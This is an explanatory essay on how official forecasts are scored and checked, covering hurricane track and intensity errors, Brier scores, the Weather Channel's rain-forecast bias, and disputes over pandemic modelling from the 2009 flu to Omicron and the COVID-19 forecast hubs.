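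Fixed rules about which forecasts count leave little room for picking flattering cases. The National Hurricane Center scores every regular forecast, provided the system was a tropical cyclone both at the start of the forecast and at the time being forecast. When a storm changes suddenly and forecasters issue a special advisory, the original forecast stays in the record, whereas before 2005 the special one replaced it. The rules do have a gap. If a storm dies on the fourth day, the center doesn't score the position forecast for the fifth, even though the forecast wrongly had the storm surviving.

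Average error also depends on how hard the storms were to predict. To allow for this, the centre runs a simple statistical model called CLIPER5 on the same storms. CLIPER5 projects a path from the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, with no information about the present state of the atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which the official forecast improves on it:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

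In 2025 the average 48-hour Atlantic track error was 53.4 nautical miles for the official forecast and 190.6 for the baseline, so the official forecast's skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6 = 72%. A similar model, Decay-SHIFOR5, is the baseline for intensity forecasts.

Some critics think these baselines are poor measures of forecast difficulty and would prefer a comparison with the average of the leading computer models. The centre's own unpublished study partly supports the critics. Between 1990 and 2009, the baseline's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at five days. The annual report also includes the tougher comparison with the model average.

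### Fifty years of errors

The table gives average forecast errors for the Atlantic. The figures from the 1990s to 2024 come from the National Hurricane Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors* and *Average NHC Atlantic Intensity Forecast Errors*. Those for the 1970s come from an older edition of the track table that the center compiled in 2012, and those for 2025 come from its latest annual report.

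| Period | Track, 24 h (nautical miles) | Track, 48 h | Track, 72 h | Track, 120 h | Intensity, 48 h (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 115.6 | 252.5 | 384.0 | – | – |
| 1990s | 88.4 | 164.2 | 245.5 | – | 15.3 |
| 2000s | 61.2 | 112.6 | 167.2 | 282.7 | 14.7 |
| 2010s | 40.5 | 70.2 | 103.4 | 189.0 | 12.1 |
| 2020–24 | 34.3 | 58.7 | 89.8 | 185.4 | 10.0 |
| 2025 | 32.6 | 53.4 | 85.2 | 162.0 | 13.7 |

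A three-day forecast in the early 2020s was about as accurate as a one-day forecast in the 1990s. The 1970s row leaves out depressions because the National Hurricane Center has no digital record of forecasts for many of them before 1989. This makes the improvement look slightly smaller than it was, since depressions are harder to track. Leaving them out of the 1990s figure as well would lower the three-day error from 245.5 to 233.

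Forecasts of a storm's intensity have improved more slowly than forecasts of its track. The 48-hour track error fell by nearly two thirds between the 1990s and 2020–24, while the 48-hour intensity error fell by about one third.

A single year's error is a poor measure of forecasting skill because it depends partly on which storms form. Storms that stay in the steady trade winds are easier to predict than those that reach the westerlies further north. The three-day track error fell 40%, from 111 nautical miles in 2023 to 67 in 2024, but forecasters did not improve that much in a year. The National Hurricane Center therefore describes its accuracy with five years of errors, and it uses the same errors to draw the "cone" on its public maps. The cone encloses a series of circles around the forecast positions, each large enough to contain two thirds of the previous five years' errors. For 2026,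 the Atlantic circle at 48 hours has a radius of 62 nautical miles, five fewer than the year before. The centre's past errors thus determine how much uncertainty it shows the public, and a run of bad seasons would widen the cone.

### The 2025 season

The latest annual *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), dated 30 March 2026, shows that Atlantic track forecasts beat their five-year average at every range. They still missed the centre's official goal, under a federal law on agency performance, of a 52-nautical-mile error at 48 hours. Five-day forecasts also placed storms, on average, 120 nautical miles too far to the east-north-east.

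Intensity forecasts were worse than the five-year average at every range, and 40% to 50% worse from 60 hours onwards. The error at 48 hours was 13.7 knots, against a goal of 10. Five-day forecasts underestimated storm intensity by almost 9 knots on average.

The centre says the storms were unusually difficult to forecast. Three hurricanes reached Category 5, and there were 23 episodes of rapid intensification, meaning a gain of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Because the baseline was fixed in advance, outsiders can use it to check whether the storms were harder or the forecasting was worse. The baseline's 48-hour error rose 40% above its five-year average, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, while the official error rose 37%, so skill increased slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%.

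The centre had described the season more favourably a few months earlier. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) acknowledged the larger intensity errors but called 2025 one of the most skilful years for intensity forecasting, and did not mention the federal goals. It gave a whole section to Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica. Four days before landfall, the centre had forecast a position only about 11 nautical miles from where Melissa came ashore. These statements were true but selective. The full report also lists the failures, such as the forecasts for the tracks of Imelda and Fernand and for the strength of Jerry, which did not intensify as predicted.

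The report also shows a competitor doing better. In 2025 the centre used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind. On the Atlantic forecasts available for both, DeepMind's average 48-hour track error was 41.4 nautical miles and the centre's was 49.2, although the centre was slightly better at five days. An agency distorting its record to protect its reputation would have had good reason to leave that comparison out. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that DeepMind's track forecasts were ahead again, based on scores from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre.

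### Scoring a probability

Many official assessments are probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain, so their error cannot be measured in units like miles. The usual measure is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

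Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on five days and a 20% chance on five others. It rains on four of the first five and one of the second five. On the 80% days, each of the four wet days adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to her total and the dry day adds 0.8² = 0.64, for a sum of 0.80. The 20% days also add up to 0.80, so her Brier score is 1.60 / 10 = 0.16.

She is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 80% of her 80% days and 20% of her 20% days. But a colleague who said 50% every day would be perfectly calibrated too, because it rained on five days out of ten. His forecasts would be useless for deciding when to take an umbrella. His Brier score would be 0.25 and hers is 0.16, so her skill relative to him is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 36%. A good forecaster has to be calibrated and also tell wet days from dry ones.

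Now suppose another colleague has the same information as she does but hates complaints from people caught in the rain, so he says 40% whenever he believes 20%. His 80% days cost 0.80 as before. On the others, the four dry days cost 0.16 each and the wet day 0.36, which makes 1.00, so his score is 0.18. Shading made it worse, and on average it always will. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and announces q, the expected cost is

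p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what he announces. The second is zero only if he announces what he believes. He therefore expects the best score when he is honest, but this gives him a reason to be honest only if he cares more about the score than about the complaints.

Every six hours the hurricane centre also publishes the chance that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. Cangialosi and colleagues checked 664 of these Atlantic forecasts from 2025. The two-day figures were generally well calibrated, but disturbances given a 10% to 30% chance of developing within seven days did so more often than forecast. Over 2023–25 the seven-day figures were too low across most of the range. If the centre habitually exaggerated storms, as people have accused forecasters of doing, these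 figures should have been too high.

### The wet bias

The Weather Channel, a commercial American television network and website, did overstate some low chances of rain. It did not archive its rain forecasts, so two engineers copied them from its website every day for 14 months, starting in November 2004. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared about 169,000 of these forecasts with rainfall records from weather stations near 42 American cities. Near-term forecasts of a 40% to 90% chance of rain were well calibrated. But when the company gave a 20% chance of rain for the rest of the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

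There were 4,930 forecasts of a 20% chance of rain. If 20% had been right, it would have rained after about 986 of them, but it rained after about 270, or 5.5%. With that many forecasts, luck would almost never move the frequency more than 1.5 percentage points from 20%. A few dozen of these forecasts would have been enough to reveal the exaggeration, but no single forecast could.

The reason for the bias is less clear. Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, reproduces an article by the statistician Nate Silver in which Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, tells him that with unbiased rain forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble". People curse the forecaster when they get wet on a picnic but don't mind unexpected sunshine. Econlib quotes a passage from Silver's book that calls the bias deliberate.

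Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, described a more mundane mechanism. The company's forecasters edited a description rather than a probability, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The program appeared to treat all probabilities below 30%, the cutoff for a "dry" forecast, as nearly equivalent, which could produce the bias without anyone intending it. The two accounts are compatible, because a company that benefits commercially from a flaw has little reason to fix it. But the forecast record alone shows only the bias, and the evidence of motive comes from Rose's interview.

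A larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), found a clearer case of shading. It analysed nearly 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010 and confirmed that The Weather Channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. The company had a policy against it because it believed viewers would think the forecaster had no idea. But where it rains about one day in five, a 50% forecast means rain is much more likely than usual. The company was adjusting its numbers to suit its audience even where it had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

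The National Weather Service's forecasts were imperfect too. In the warm half of the year, its three-day forecasts gave an average chance of rain of 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of the gap may be because the service generally left chances below 20% off its web page and the researchers counted a blank as zero. Even so, its forecasts had more skill than The Weather Channel's, at 47% against 42% for the next day in the cool season. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) compared the Weather Service with local media in Oklahoma City in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* and found that which forecaster is better can depend on the measure.

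### Who keeps the score?

Unlike Bickel and his colleagues, the hurricane centre has a stake in the forecasts it scores, and it also produces the best track they are scored against. Cangialosi and colleagues call the best track "subjectively smoothed" because specialists deliberately remove short wobbles that a six-hourly series cannot represent. As a result, the best track may place a clearly visible eye 5 to 10 miles from where it was at that moment.

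A specialist who wanted to make the forecasts look better could in principle shift a storm's recorded track towards them. At long range this would gain little, because satellite images and aircraft readings, which outsiders can also get, locate a strong hurricane closely, and a few miles hardly matter when the average five-day error is 162. They matter more at 12 hours, when the average error is 20. Wind speed leaves more room for adjustment because specialists often have to estimate a storm's peak wind without a direct measurement. The missed goals are some evidence that nobody is adjusting the record. The forecasting centre missed its 2025 track goal by 1.4 nautical miles, a gap that generous smoothing of the track could easily have closed.

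Outsiders can also see whether the National Hurricane Center rewrites old scores. A 2008 copy of its track table, kept in a University of North Texas web archive, gives the average 24-hour error for 1995 as 89.5 nautical miles over 502 forecasts. The 2025 edition gives 89.3 nautical miles over 505 forecasts. One would expect small revisions like this when specialists correct old data.

A body without a long public history has to do more to show that it did not alter its forecasts afterwards. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which concerns forecasts for small farmers, recommends that forecasters archive each forecast when they issue it, not at the end of the season. A company that wants to keep its forecasts private can deposit them with a trusted third party or publish a hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing the file would change the code, so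 the company could not swap in a better forecast once the weather was known. The paper also recommends scoring forecasts regularly, for example every week, because scoring only those made a week before a known event leaves out false alarms.

Even a complete and honest record covers only the forecasts in it. NOAA's unsigned statement about Alabama was not a forecast, so it did not affect the hurricane centre's 2019 scores.

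### Scenarios and rare events

Outsiders can score a scenario directly only if its assumptions came true, which they seldom do. A modeller can later rerun the model with people's actual behaviour and check whether it gives the right number of hospital admissions. This tests the model, but not whether the original assumptions were a reasonable choice, which is usually what the accusers dispute. A good score on short-range epidemic forecasts therefore does not vindicate a scenario from the same team.

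For rare events the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose an agency says that something happens with probability p₀, and a critic thinks the true probability is p₁. How many cases would settle it? By convention, the critic accepts a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an agency that is right, and wants an 80% chance of catching one that is wrong. The usual normal approximation then gives the number of cases as

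n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

If the agency says 10% and the truth is 20%, detecting the error with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes [(1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or about 86 cases. A weather service can collect that many in a season. The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts came true 5.5% of the time, so 46 would have been enough, and the company issued that many for a single city in about half a year.

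But if an agency says a flood has a 1% chance in any year, and the true chance is 2%, the formula gives about 980 years. The agency would be wrong by a factor of two in both examples. The normal approximation is rough for events this rare, but a more exact method would still give centuries rather than decades.

Pooling records from many rivers helps, since a hundred rivers watched for ten years give 1,000 river-years. But the full benefit depends on the rivers flooding independently, and one storm can flood a dozen of them in a night. The hurricane centre's 664 Atlantic outlooks amount to fewer than 664 separate tests, because many describe the same disturbance six hours apart. Bickel and colleagues treated rain forecasts as independent for simplicity, but warned that dependence would widen the range of results that chance can explain.

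Even hurricane forecasters run short of cases. The centre could score only 64 five-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, and according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), Atlantic activity was below normal the following season. A bank supervisor judging the risk of a general collapse, or an institute judging whether an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe, has far fewer cases to pool. Both can build a record on smaller, more frequent events. A good record on forecasts of 10% is some reason to believe a forecast of 1%, but that extrapolation cannot be checked against the record.

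### Does a record win public trust?

The National Hurricane Center (2005) set up its verification pages because people kept asking how accurate its forecasts were. It is much less certain whether such answers increase public trust.

The available evidence on whether a published record builds trust is indirect. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, reports that people who use forecasts at work put more trust in competent forecasters, in forecasts that come with an explanation and in those that combine several methods. A published record could help show competence, but this finding covers professionals, not the general public. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) concludes that people trust a forecast more when it comes with a probability. That finding is about format, so it would apply even to a forecaster who had never published a score.

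Australia's Bureau of Meteorology built a system that shows its forecasters every day how their recent forecasts turned out. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (2024) credits the system with making forecasts more accurate and building trust among users. That may well be right, but users could have come to trust the forecasts because they were more accurate, without knowing that the Bureau was checking them.

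Respondents in the tornado surveys badly misjudged the local share of false alarms, which suggests that most people don't consult such records.

Some of the people who would have to publish their forecasts expect it to harm them. In interviews for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), one participant described public health staff whose default view was that making anything public invites criticism. Another recalled that Nigel Lawson, a former British finance minister, had used badly wrong oil price forecasts in 2014 to disparage forecasting as an industry. These fears and anecdotes do not measure how publication affects trust.

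Nobody appears to have directly tested whether seeing an agency's forecast record makes people more willing to act on its next warning. Researchers could do this by showing the full record, good or bad, to a random half of a sample and comparing how willing each half is to act.

The case that a record makes a body easier to defend is stronger, though it rests on examples. Few people open a spreadsheet of track errors, but investigators, journalists and rival forecasters do. When officials rebuked the Birmingham office over Dorian, a five-year average had already been published, and the storm's forecasts had done better than that average. The hurricane centre's seven-day outlooks tend to give probabilities that are too low, which counts against the claim that it exaggerates. A record protects only a body that has done well. The Weather Channel had no archive of its own, and the one that outsiders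 compiled counted against the company.

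## Were the accusations against pandemic modellers right?

Pandemic modellers came under attack before they had a public record like the hurricane centre's. In four prominent disputes, from the 2009 flu to the Omicron variant of Covid-19, nobody has shown that officials or modellers invented a result. Critics had better grounds for complaining about what officials withheld and which assumptions modellers chose.

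### The 2009 flu

In April 2009 laboratories identified a new H1N1 flu virus, widely called swine flu, in patients from Mexico and the United States. On 11 June Margaret Chan, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared a pandemic. Her declaration activated contracts that some governments had already signed to buy vaccine.

The virus then killed far fewer people than officials had feared. Britain's government had published a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths, a bad but believable outcome for planners to prepare for, and the country recorded 457. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, cites JP Morgan's estimate that drug companies made $7 billion to $10 billion from the vaccines. Some European politicians accused WHO of declaring a fake pandemic on the advice of experts who stood to gain.

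*WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation by the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that scientists who did paid work for drug makers had helped write WHO's advice for years, and that WHO had not disclosed this to readers. Fred Hayden, an influenza expert, wrote WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs, which said countries planning to use such drugs in a pandemic would need to stockpile them. Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time.

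The Emergency Committee, whose 16 members advised Chan on the declaration, was even more secretive. WHO named only its chairman, John Mackenzie, arguing that anonymity protected the others from outside pressure. Cohen and Carter identified three more members. One of them, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine maker GlaxoSmithKline in 2009. Cohen and Carter asked whether the industry had supporters on the committee who pressed for a declaration, but they had no evidence that anyone did.

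Later that month the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members sit in national parliaments, passed a resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), that condemned "grave shortcomings" in transparency and said WHO had "vastly overestimated" the danger. On the industry, it expressed only concern about "possible influence". Chan replied that commercial interests had never entered her decision (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). Butler thought the investigations had thrown unsubstantiated suspicion on WHO's advisers (*Flu experts rebut conflict claims*).

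A third investigation, by a committee of outside experts that WHO convened under Harvey Fineberg, president of the American Institute of Medicine, had better access because it could read internal documents. In WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the committee reported no evidence that companies had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. It also pointed out that WHO had held back the declaration until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several parts of the world. Somebody who wanted to trigger the contracts would have had no reason to wait.

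The committee was not fully independent. According to Cohen and Carter, 13 of its original 29 members came from the roster from which WHO picks emergency committees, and one was Mackenzie, who later resigned from the review. Its report still criticised WHO for keeping the advisers' names secret, managing their conflicts of interest too late and dismissing legitimate criticism.

The committee also examined the charge that WHO had loosened its definition of a pandemic. A page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO removed the phrase in early May 2009. The committee found that the page had been wrong, because the official definition depended only on how widely a virus spread, but it criticised WHO for changing the page without notice or explanation. The correction was reasonable, but to outsiders it looked like a convenient change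 to the rules.

WHO published the names of its Emergency Committee members in August 2010, once the pandemic was over. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists interests for five members and an adviser. In three cases the money had gone to the member's laboratory or institute. Monto had consulted for five drug companies, each of which paid him less than $10,000. WHO decided that none of these interests justified excluding anyone. If it had published the same list in June 2009, its critics would have had much less to speculate about.

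The claim that WHO vastly overestimated the danger relies partly on hindsight. An early study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico found that 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died, many of them young. Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people worldwide in its first year, most of them under 65. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer told Cohen and Carter that WHO had no scientific basis for its estimate of 2 billion cases, but Van Kerkhove and colleagues (2013) later found from blood samples in 19 countries that the virus had infected roughly a quarter of people. WHO's real failing was that it never gave the public a clear measure of severity, so the word "pandemic", which referred only to spread, sounded like a prediction of mass death.

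WHO therefore withheld relevant information, which comes close to selective release. The evidence of capture is weak for the declaration but stronger for the earlier advice on antivirals. Governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling the drugs. A main selling point of Tamiflu was a Roche-sponsored study, co-authored by Hayden, that found 60% fewer hospital admissions. Independent reviewers from the Cochrane Collaboration could not verify that result.

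### Half a million deaths

The adviser on WHO's list was Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London. On 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown, his team published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which became known as Report 9. The number that drew most attention was 510,000 deaths in Great Britain.

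The team adapted a simulation it had built years earlier for flu. The simulation creates an artificial population, places people in households according to census data and population density, and assigns them to schools and workplaces. Infectious people can infect others at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, where they mostly meet people who live nearby. About a third of infections happen in each of these settings. Some infected people go to hospital and some die. The risk of death rises from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people over 80.

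The modellers tested a policy by changing how often people in the model met. For household quarantine, they assumed that half of affected households would comply, and that for 14 days contact within those households would double while their contact with the community would fall by 75%. In the model, policies that left most people free to mix, such as isolating the sick and shielding the over-70s, roughly halved deaths but still overwhelmed intensive care. The team concluded that only a much broader package of policies could prevent this.

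The 510,000 deaths belonged to a scenario in which the government did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called it unlikely in the sentence that introduced the results. It also assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start, a number called R₀, and that 0.9% of infected people would die. A textbook formula gives the share of the population, z, that such an epidemic eventually infects if everyone mixes evenly:

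z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

With R₀ = 2.4, z, the share of people infected, is about 88%. With a fatality rate of 0.9%, deaths among Great Britain's roughly 65 million people would come to 65 million × 0.88 × 0.009, or about 515,000. The close match with Imperial's figure is partly luck, because in its simulation people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues, and only 81% were infected. But anyone who accepted Imperial's R₀ and fatality rate would have expected roughly half a million deaths without running its software.

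The published range for deaths was too narrow. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* gives it as 410,000 to 550,000, which covers different values of R₀. The team's own 95% range for the fatality rate was 0.4% to 1.4%, which gives about 230,000 to 800,000 deaths in the simple formula. Readers who saw only the published range would have thought the death estimate far more certain than it was.

Within days, critics said Ferguson had abandoned his estimate, because he had told members of Parliament that deaths might stay below 20,000. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking website, rejected the claim. The lower figure assumed strict measures, and Report 9 had already given a range of 5,600 to 48,000 deaths for that case. Ferguson still expected up to about 500,000 deaths without such measures.

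Critics have also cited his earlier work as a record of exaggeration. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* notes that in 2002 his team gave a worst case of 150,000 deaths from BSE, or mad cow disease, and that only 177 people died. The team's 95% interval for deaths from infected beef was 50 to 50,000. The outcome fell within that interval, so the forecast was not wrong, but a thousandfold range is not much use.

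A better criticism of Report 9 is that its baseline left out voluntary changes in behaviour. *The coronavirus response* examines how such models compare an epidemic "without" interventions to one "with" them, which makes the effects look dramatic. People facing a deadly virus avoid each other without being told to, so the difference between the two curves overstates what the government's orders achieve. Sweden never ordered its people to stay at home, though it did ban large gatherings. Adjusted for population, 510,000 British deaths would equal about 80,000 Swedish ones, but Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000 by the end of July 2020. Ferguson and colleagues had said that people would probably change their behaviour even without government orders, but they published no scenario in which this was the only change.

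### The attack on Imperial's code

The Imperial team did not publish its code at first. When the team released a cleaned-up version, some engineers who examined the code called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (*Nature*, 2020).

The critics' main complaint was technical. The simulation uses random numbers to decide who infects whom, so two runs normally differ. Two runs started from the same "seed", a number that fixes the random sequence, should give identical results, but in some modes they did not. In one comparison the totals differed by about 80,000 deaths. The Imperial team replied that it averaged over many runs and that the problem disappeared when the program ran on a single processor core. The critics were right that this was a bug, and it makes other errors harder to find. But it did not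 show that anyone had tampered with the results, and a projection of half a million deaths would still be very large if it were off by 80,000.

Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher who co-founded Codecheck, a service that reruns the programs behind scientific studies, tested whether he could reproduce the results of Report 9. According to the University of Cambridge, his output matched the files that Ferguson supplied, and most of his numbers were within 5% of the report's. This is good evidence that the team did not invent its figures. But Eglen ran the rewritten program. He also did not review the epidemiology, so his certificate does not cover whether the assumptions were sensible.

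Another team, which included Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science, reproduced the original program's results exactly, though only on one cloud computing system. The team also examined the assumptions in the newer program, which has 940 inputs. As CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* explains, the researchers picked 60 important inputs with Imperial's help and adjusted them by up to 20% to see how the predictions changed. They then concentrated on the 19 that mattered most and ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two scenarios with strict measures.

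The inputs in these runs typically varied by about 20% around their average. The program tripled that uncertainty in one scenario, where predicted deaths varied by 61%, and doubled it in the other. Three inputs accounted for half to two thirds of the variation: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing, and the delay before sick people isolated. Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, with a small chance of five or six times as many.

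Actual British deaths were higher than almost all of these runs predicted, partly because the epidemic had started earlier than the Imperial team thought. The comparison is imperfect because the two scenarios assumed rules for switching measures on and off that the government did not follow. Still, where Report 9's numbers can be checked against events, it predicted too few deaths under restrictions, not too many, as its accusers alleged.

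The researchers said that they could do this work only because Ferguson's team had published its code, and that some other models used in government briefings were still closed.

### Four thousand deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. Beside him, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart of winter deaths modelled by four groups. The highest curve, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day.

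The curves were scenarios that assumed no change in policy or behaviour, and the highest was several weeks old. It implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November. The actual number was about 200, so comparing the curve with the latest figures would have shown that it was already wrong. New policies could explain little of a fivefold gap that opened up in three weeks, so the usual defence of a scenario, that its assumptions had not come true, is weak here. The Cambridge group had already produced lower estimates.

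In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19* (2020), Lord Rooker complained that the slide gave no sources and that only the small print showed its information was from early October. Osborne's *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of ‘reasonable worst-case scenario’ coronavirus data* (2020) reports that the Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates official statistics, criticised the government for not releasing the data and assumptions behind the projection. Vallance expressed regret if the handling of the data had caused concern. Lord Bethell replied for the government that the regulator had objected to material in press conferences, not to the official statistics themselves (Parallel Parliament, 2020). That is true, but millions of people saw the numbers at the press conference.

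Officials showed the public an old result when better ones existed, which is selective release. The curve was not forged, and the same chart showed three lower ones. Nobody has produced evidence that officials used the old result on purpose. They rushed the announcement because the plan had leaked to the newspapers, and haste explains the outdated slide as well as intent does.

The government also didn't need to show the outdated projections, because it already had a fairly accurate warning. In September Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, was ridiculed for warning of 200 deaths a day by mid-November. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020), pointed out that deaths had reached an average of 197 a day by the last week of October, and said that the outdated projections had "muddied the waters".

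Humpherson, the regulator's director general, later wrote to MPs that data used in public should be available to everyone, with its context and sources. The UK government's *Coronavirus press conferences quality and methodology information report* describes a similar practice, in which officials publish the slides with data packs and links to sources, usually during the press conference. If they had done so on 31 October, outsiders could have found the problem within hours instead of days.

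### Modelling what officials ask for

The Omicron variant reached Britain in late November 2021. On 11 December a group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published scenarios in which about 25,000 to 75,000 people in England would die by the end of April unless the government went beyond its "Plan B", mainly masks, working from home and Covid passes. A week later SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, released modelling in which deaths peaked at 600 to 6,000 a day.

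Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*, a conservative magazine, asked on Twitter why the London group had assumed that Omicron was as severe as the previous variant, Delta. Early reports from South Africa suggested that Omicron was milder, and analysts at JP Morgan who had considered that possibility found that hospitals could probably cope. Graham Medley, a professor at the London School who chaired SAGE's modelling subgroup, replied that a scenario that required no action would not inform any decision, and that "We generally model what we are asked to model."

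Nelson took this as an admission that modellers looked at bad outcomes and left out equally likely good ones. Medley's reasoning makes sense for contingency planning, because an official deciding how many hospital beds to prepare needs to know how bad things might get, and already knows what to do if they turn out fine. But ministers deciding whether to close businesses again also needed to know how likely the bad outcomes were. Scenarios that leave out the mild cases make restrictions look more necessary than they are.

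The government did not impose further restrictions in England, so for once the policy assumption held and outsiders could check the result. Deaths in England peaked in January at fewer than 300 a day, less than half the lowest figure in SAGE's range, mainly because Omicron was milder than the modellers had assumed. On 23 December the UK Health Security Agency estimated that people with Omicron were 50% to 70% less likely than those with Delta to need hospital admission. Cutting the range by 60% gives 240 to 2,400 deaths a day, and the lower end is close to what happened. The upper end would still have been much too high, which suggests that the modellers also underestimated people's protection from vaccines or how far they would cut their contacts before Christmas.

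The London group's projected death total looks better. Between December and April, England recorded somewhat over 20,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test, close to the group's most optimistic scenario. But this comparison makes the scenario look more accurate than it was, because many of those deaths came in a later wave caused by another version of Omicron, and some of the people counted died with the virus but not from it.

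The charge of choosing convenient assumptions is stronger here than in the other three disputes, because Medley publicly described how the assumptions were chosen. But there is no evidence that officials asked for frightening numbers to justify a decision they had already made, and ministers rejected the restrictions that the numbers seemed to support. The modellers had also stated their assumptions, so Nelson could object to them before the outcome was known.

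### Forecasts on the record

By then, American modellers had spent more than a year making forecasts that anyone could check for accuracy. In April 2020 a group led by Nicholas Reich at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Every week, dozens of teams from universities, companies and government laboratories submitted forecasts of deaths for the next four weeks. They uploaded them in a common format to a public online archive that recorded the date of every change.

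Each forecast of deaths gave 11 ranges, from narrow to wide, as well as a middle value. The hub scored a range in a way that rewards precision but punishes misses. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome fell outside the range

and lower is better. Suppose one team gives an 80% range of 900 to 1,100 deaths, and another gives 600 to 1,400. Here α is 0.2, so each death outside the range costs ten points. If 1,000 people die, the first team scores 200 and the second 800. If 1,300 die, the first team missed by 200 and scores 200 + 10 × 200 = 2,200, while the second still scores 800. The hub's overall score is a weighted average over all the ranges and the middle value. As with the Brier score for rain forecasts, teams expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

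The hub also combined the teams' forecasts into an "ensemble". For most of the pandemic, it did this by taking their median. One team with an extreme forecast, or a motive to exaggerate, barely moves a median. If nine teams expect between 900 and 1,100 deaths and a tenth expects 5,000, the ensemble stays near 1,000.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 27 of the models and the ensemble. About two thirds of the models beat a simple baseline forecast that next week would look like this week. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate, while individual models did well in some places and months and badly in others. Accuracy fell the further ahead the models forecast, and for the few teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead, errors were three to five times larger than at one week.

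Forecasts of cases were worse than forecasts of deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found them least reliable when case numbers were changing fast, which is when officials most need them. The public archive shows this weakness as clearly as it shows the ensemble's success with deaths.

### Checking a scenario's assumptions

The hub's forecasts reached only a few weeks ahead because nobody could foresee policies, vaccines and new variants much further than that. For longer periods, the related COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began giving several American teams the same scenarios in December 2020. A typical round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertain factor, such as how many people would accept a vaccine, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant would spread. This design partly answers Nelson's objection, because the teams modelled the favourable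 combination as well as the unfavourable one, though somebody still had to choose the levels.

To score the projections, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first compared each scenario's assumptions with what had happened, for example by checking how many people had been vaccinated and which variant was spreading. They then judged the models by how far projected deaths, cases or hospital admissions differed from the actual numbers, but only for the weeks in which events stayed close to the assumptions.

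The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unexpected variant made them obsolete. During those periods the combined projections were more reliable than any single model's, and their ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should have. This is the best available evidence that pandemic scenarios can be scored, though it covers only one country and the method depends on someone judging how close to reality a scenario must be.

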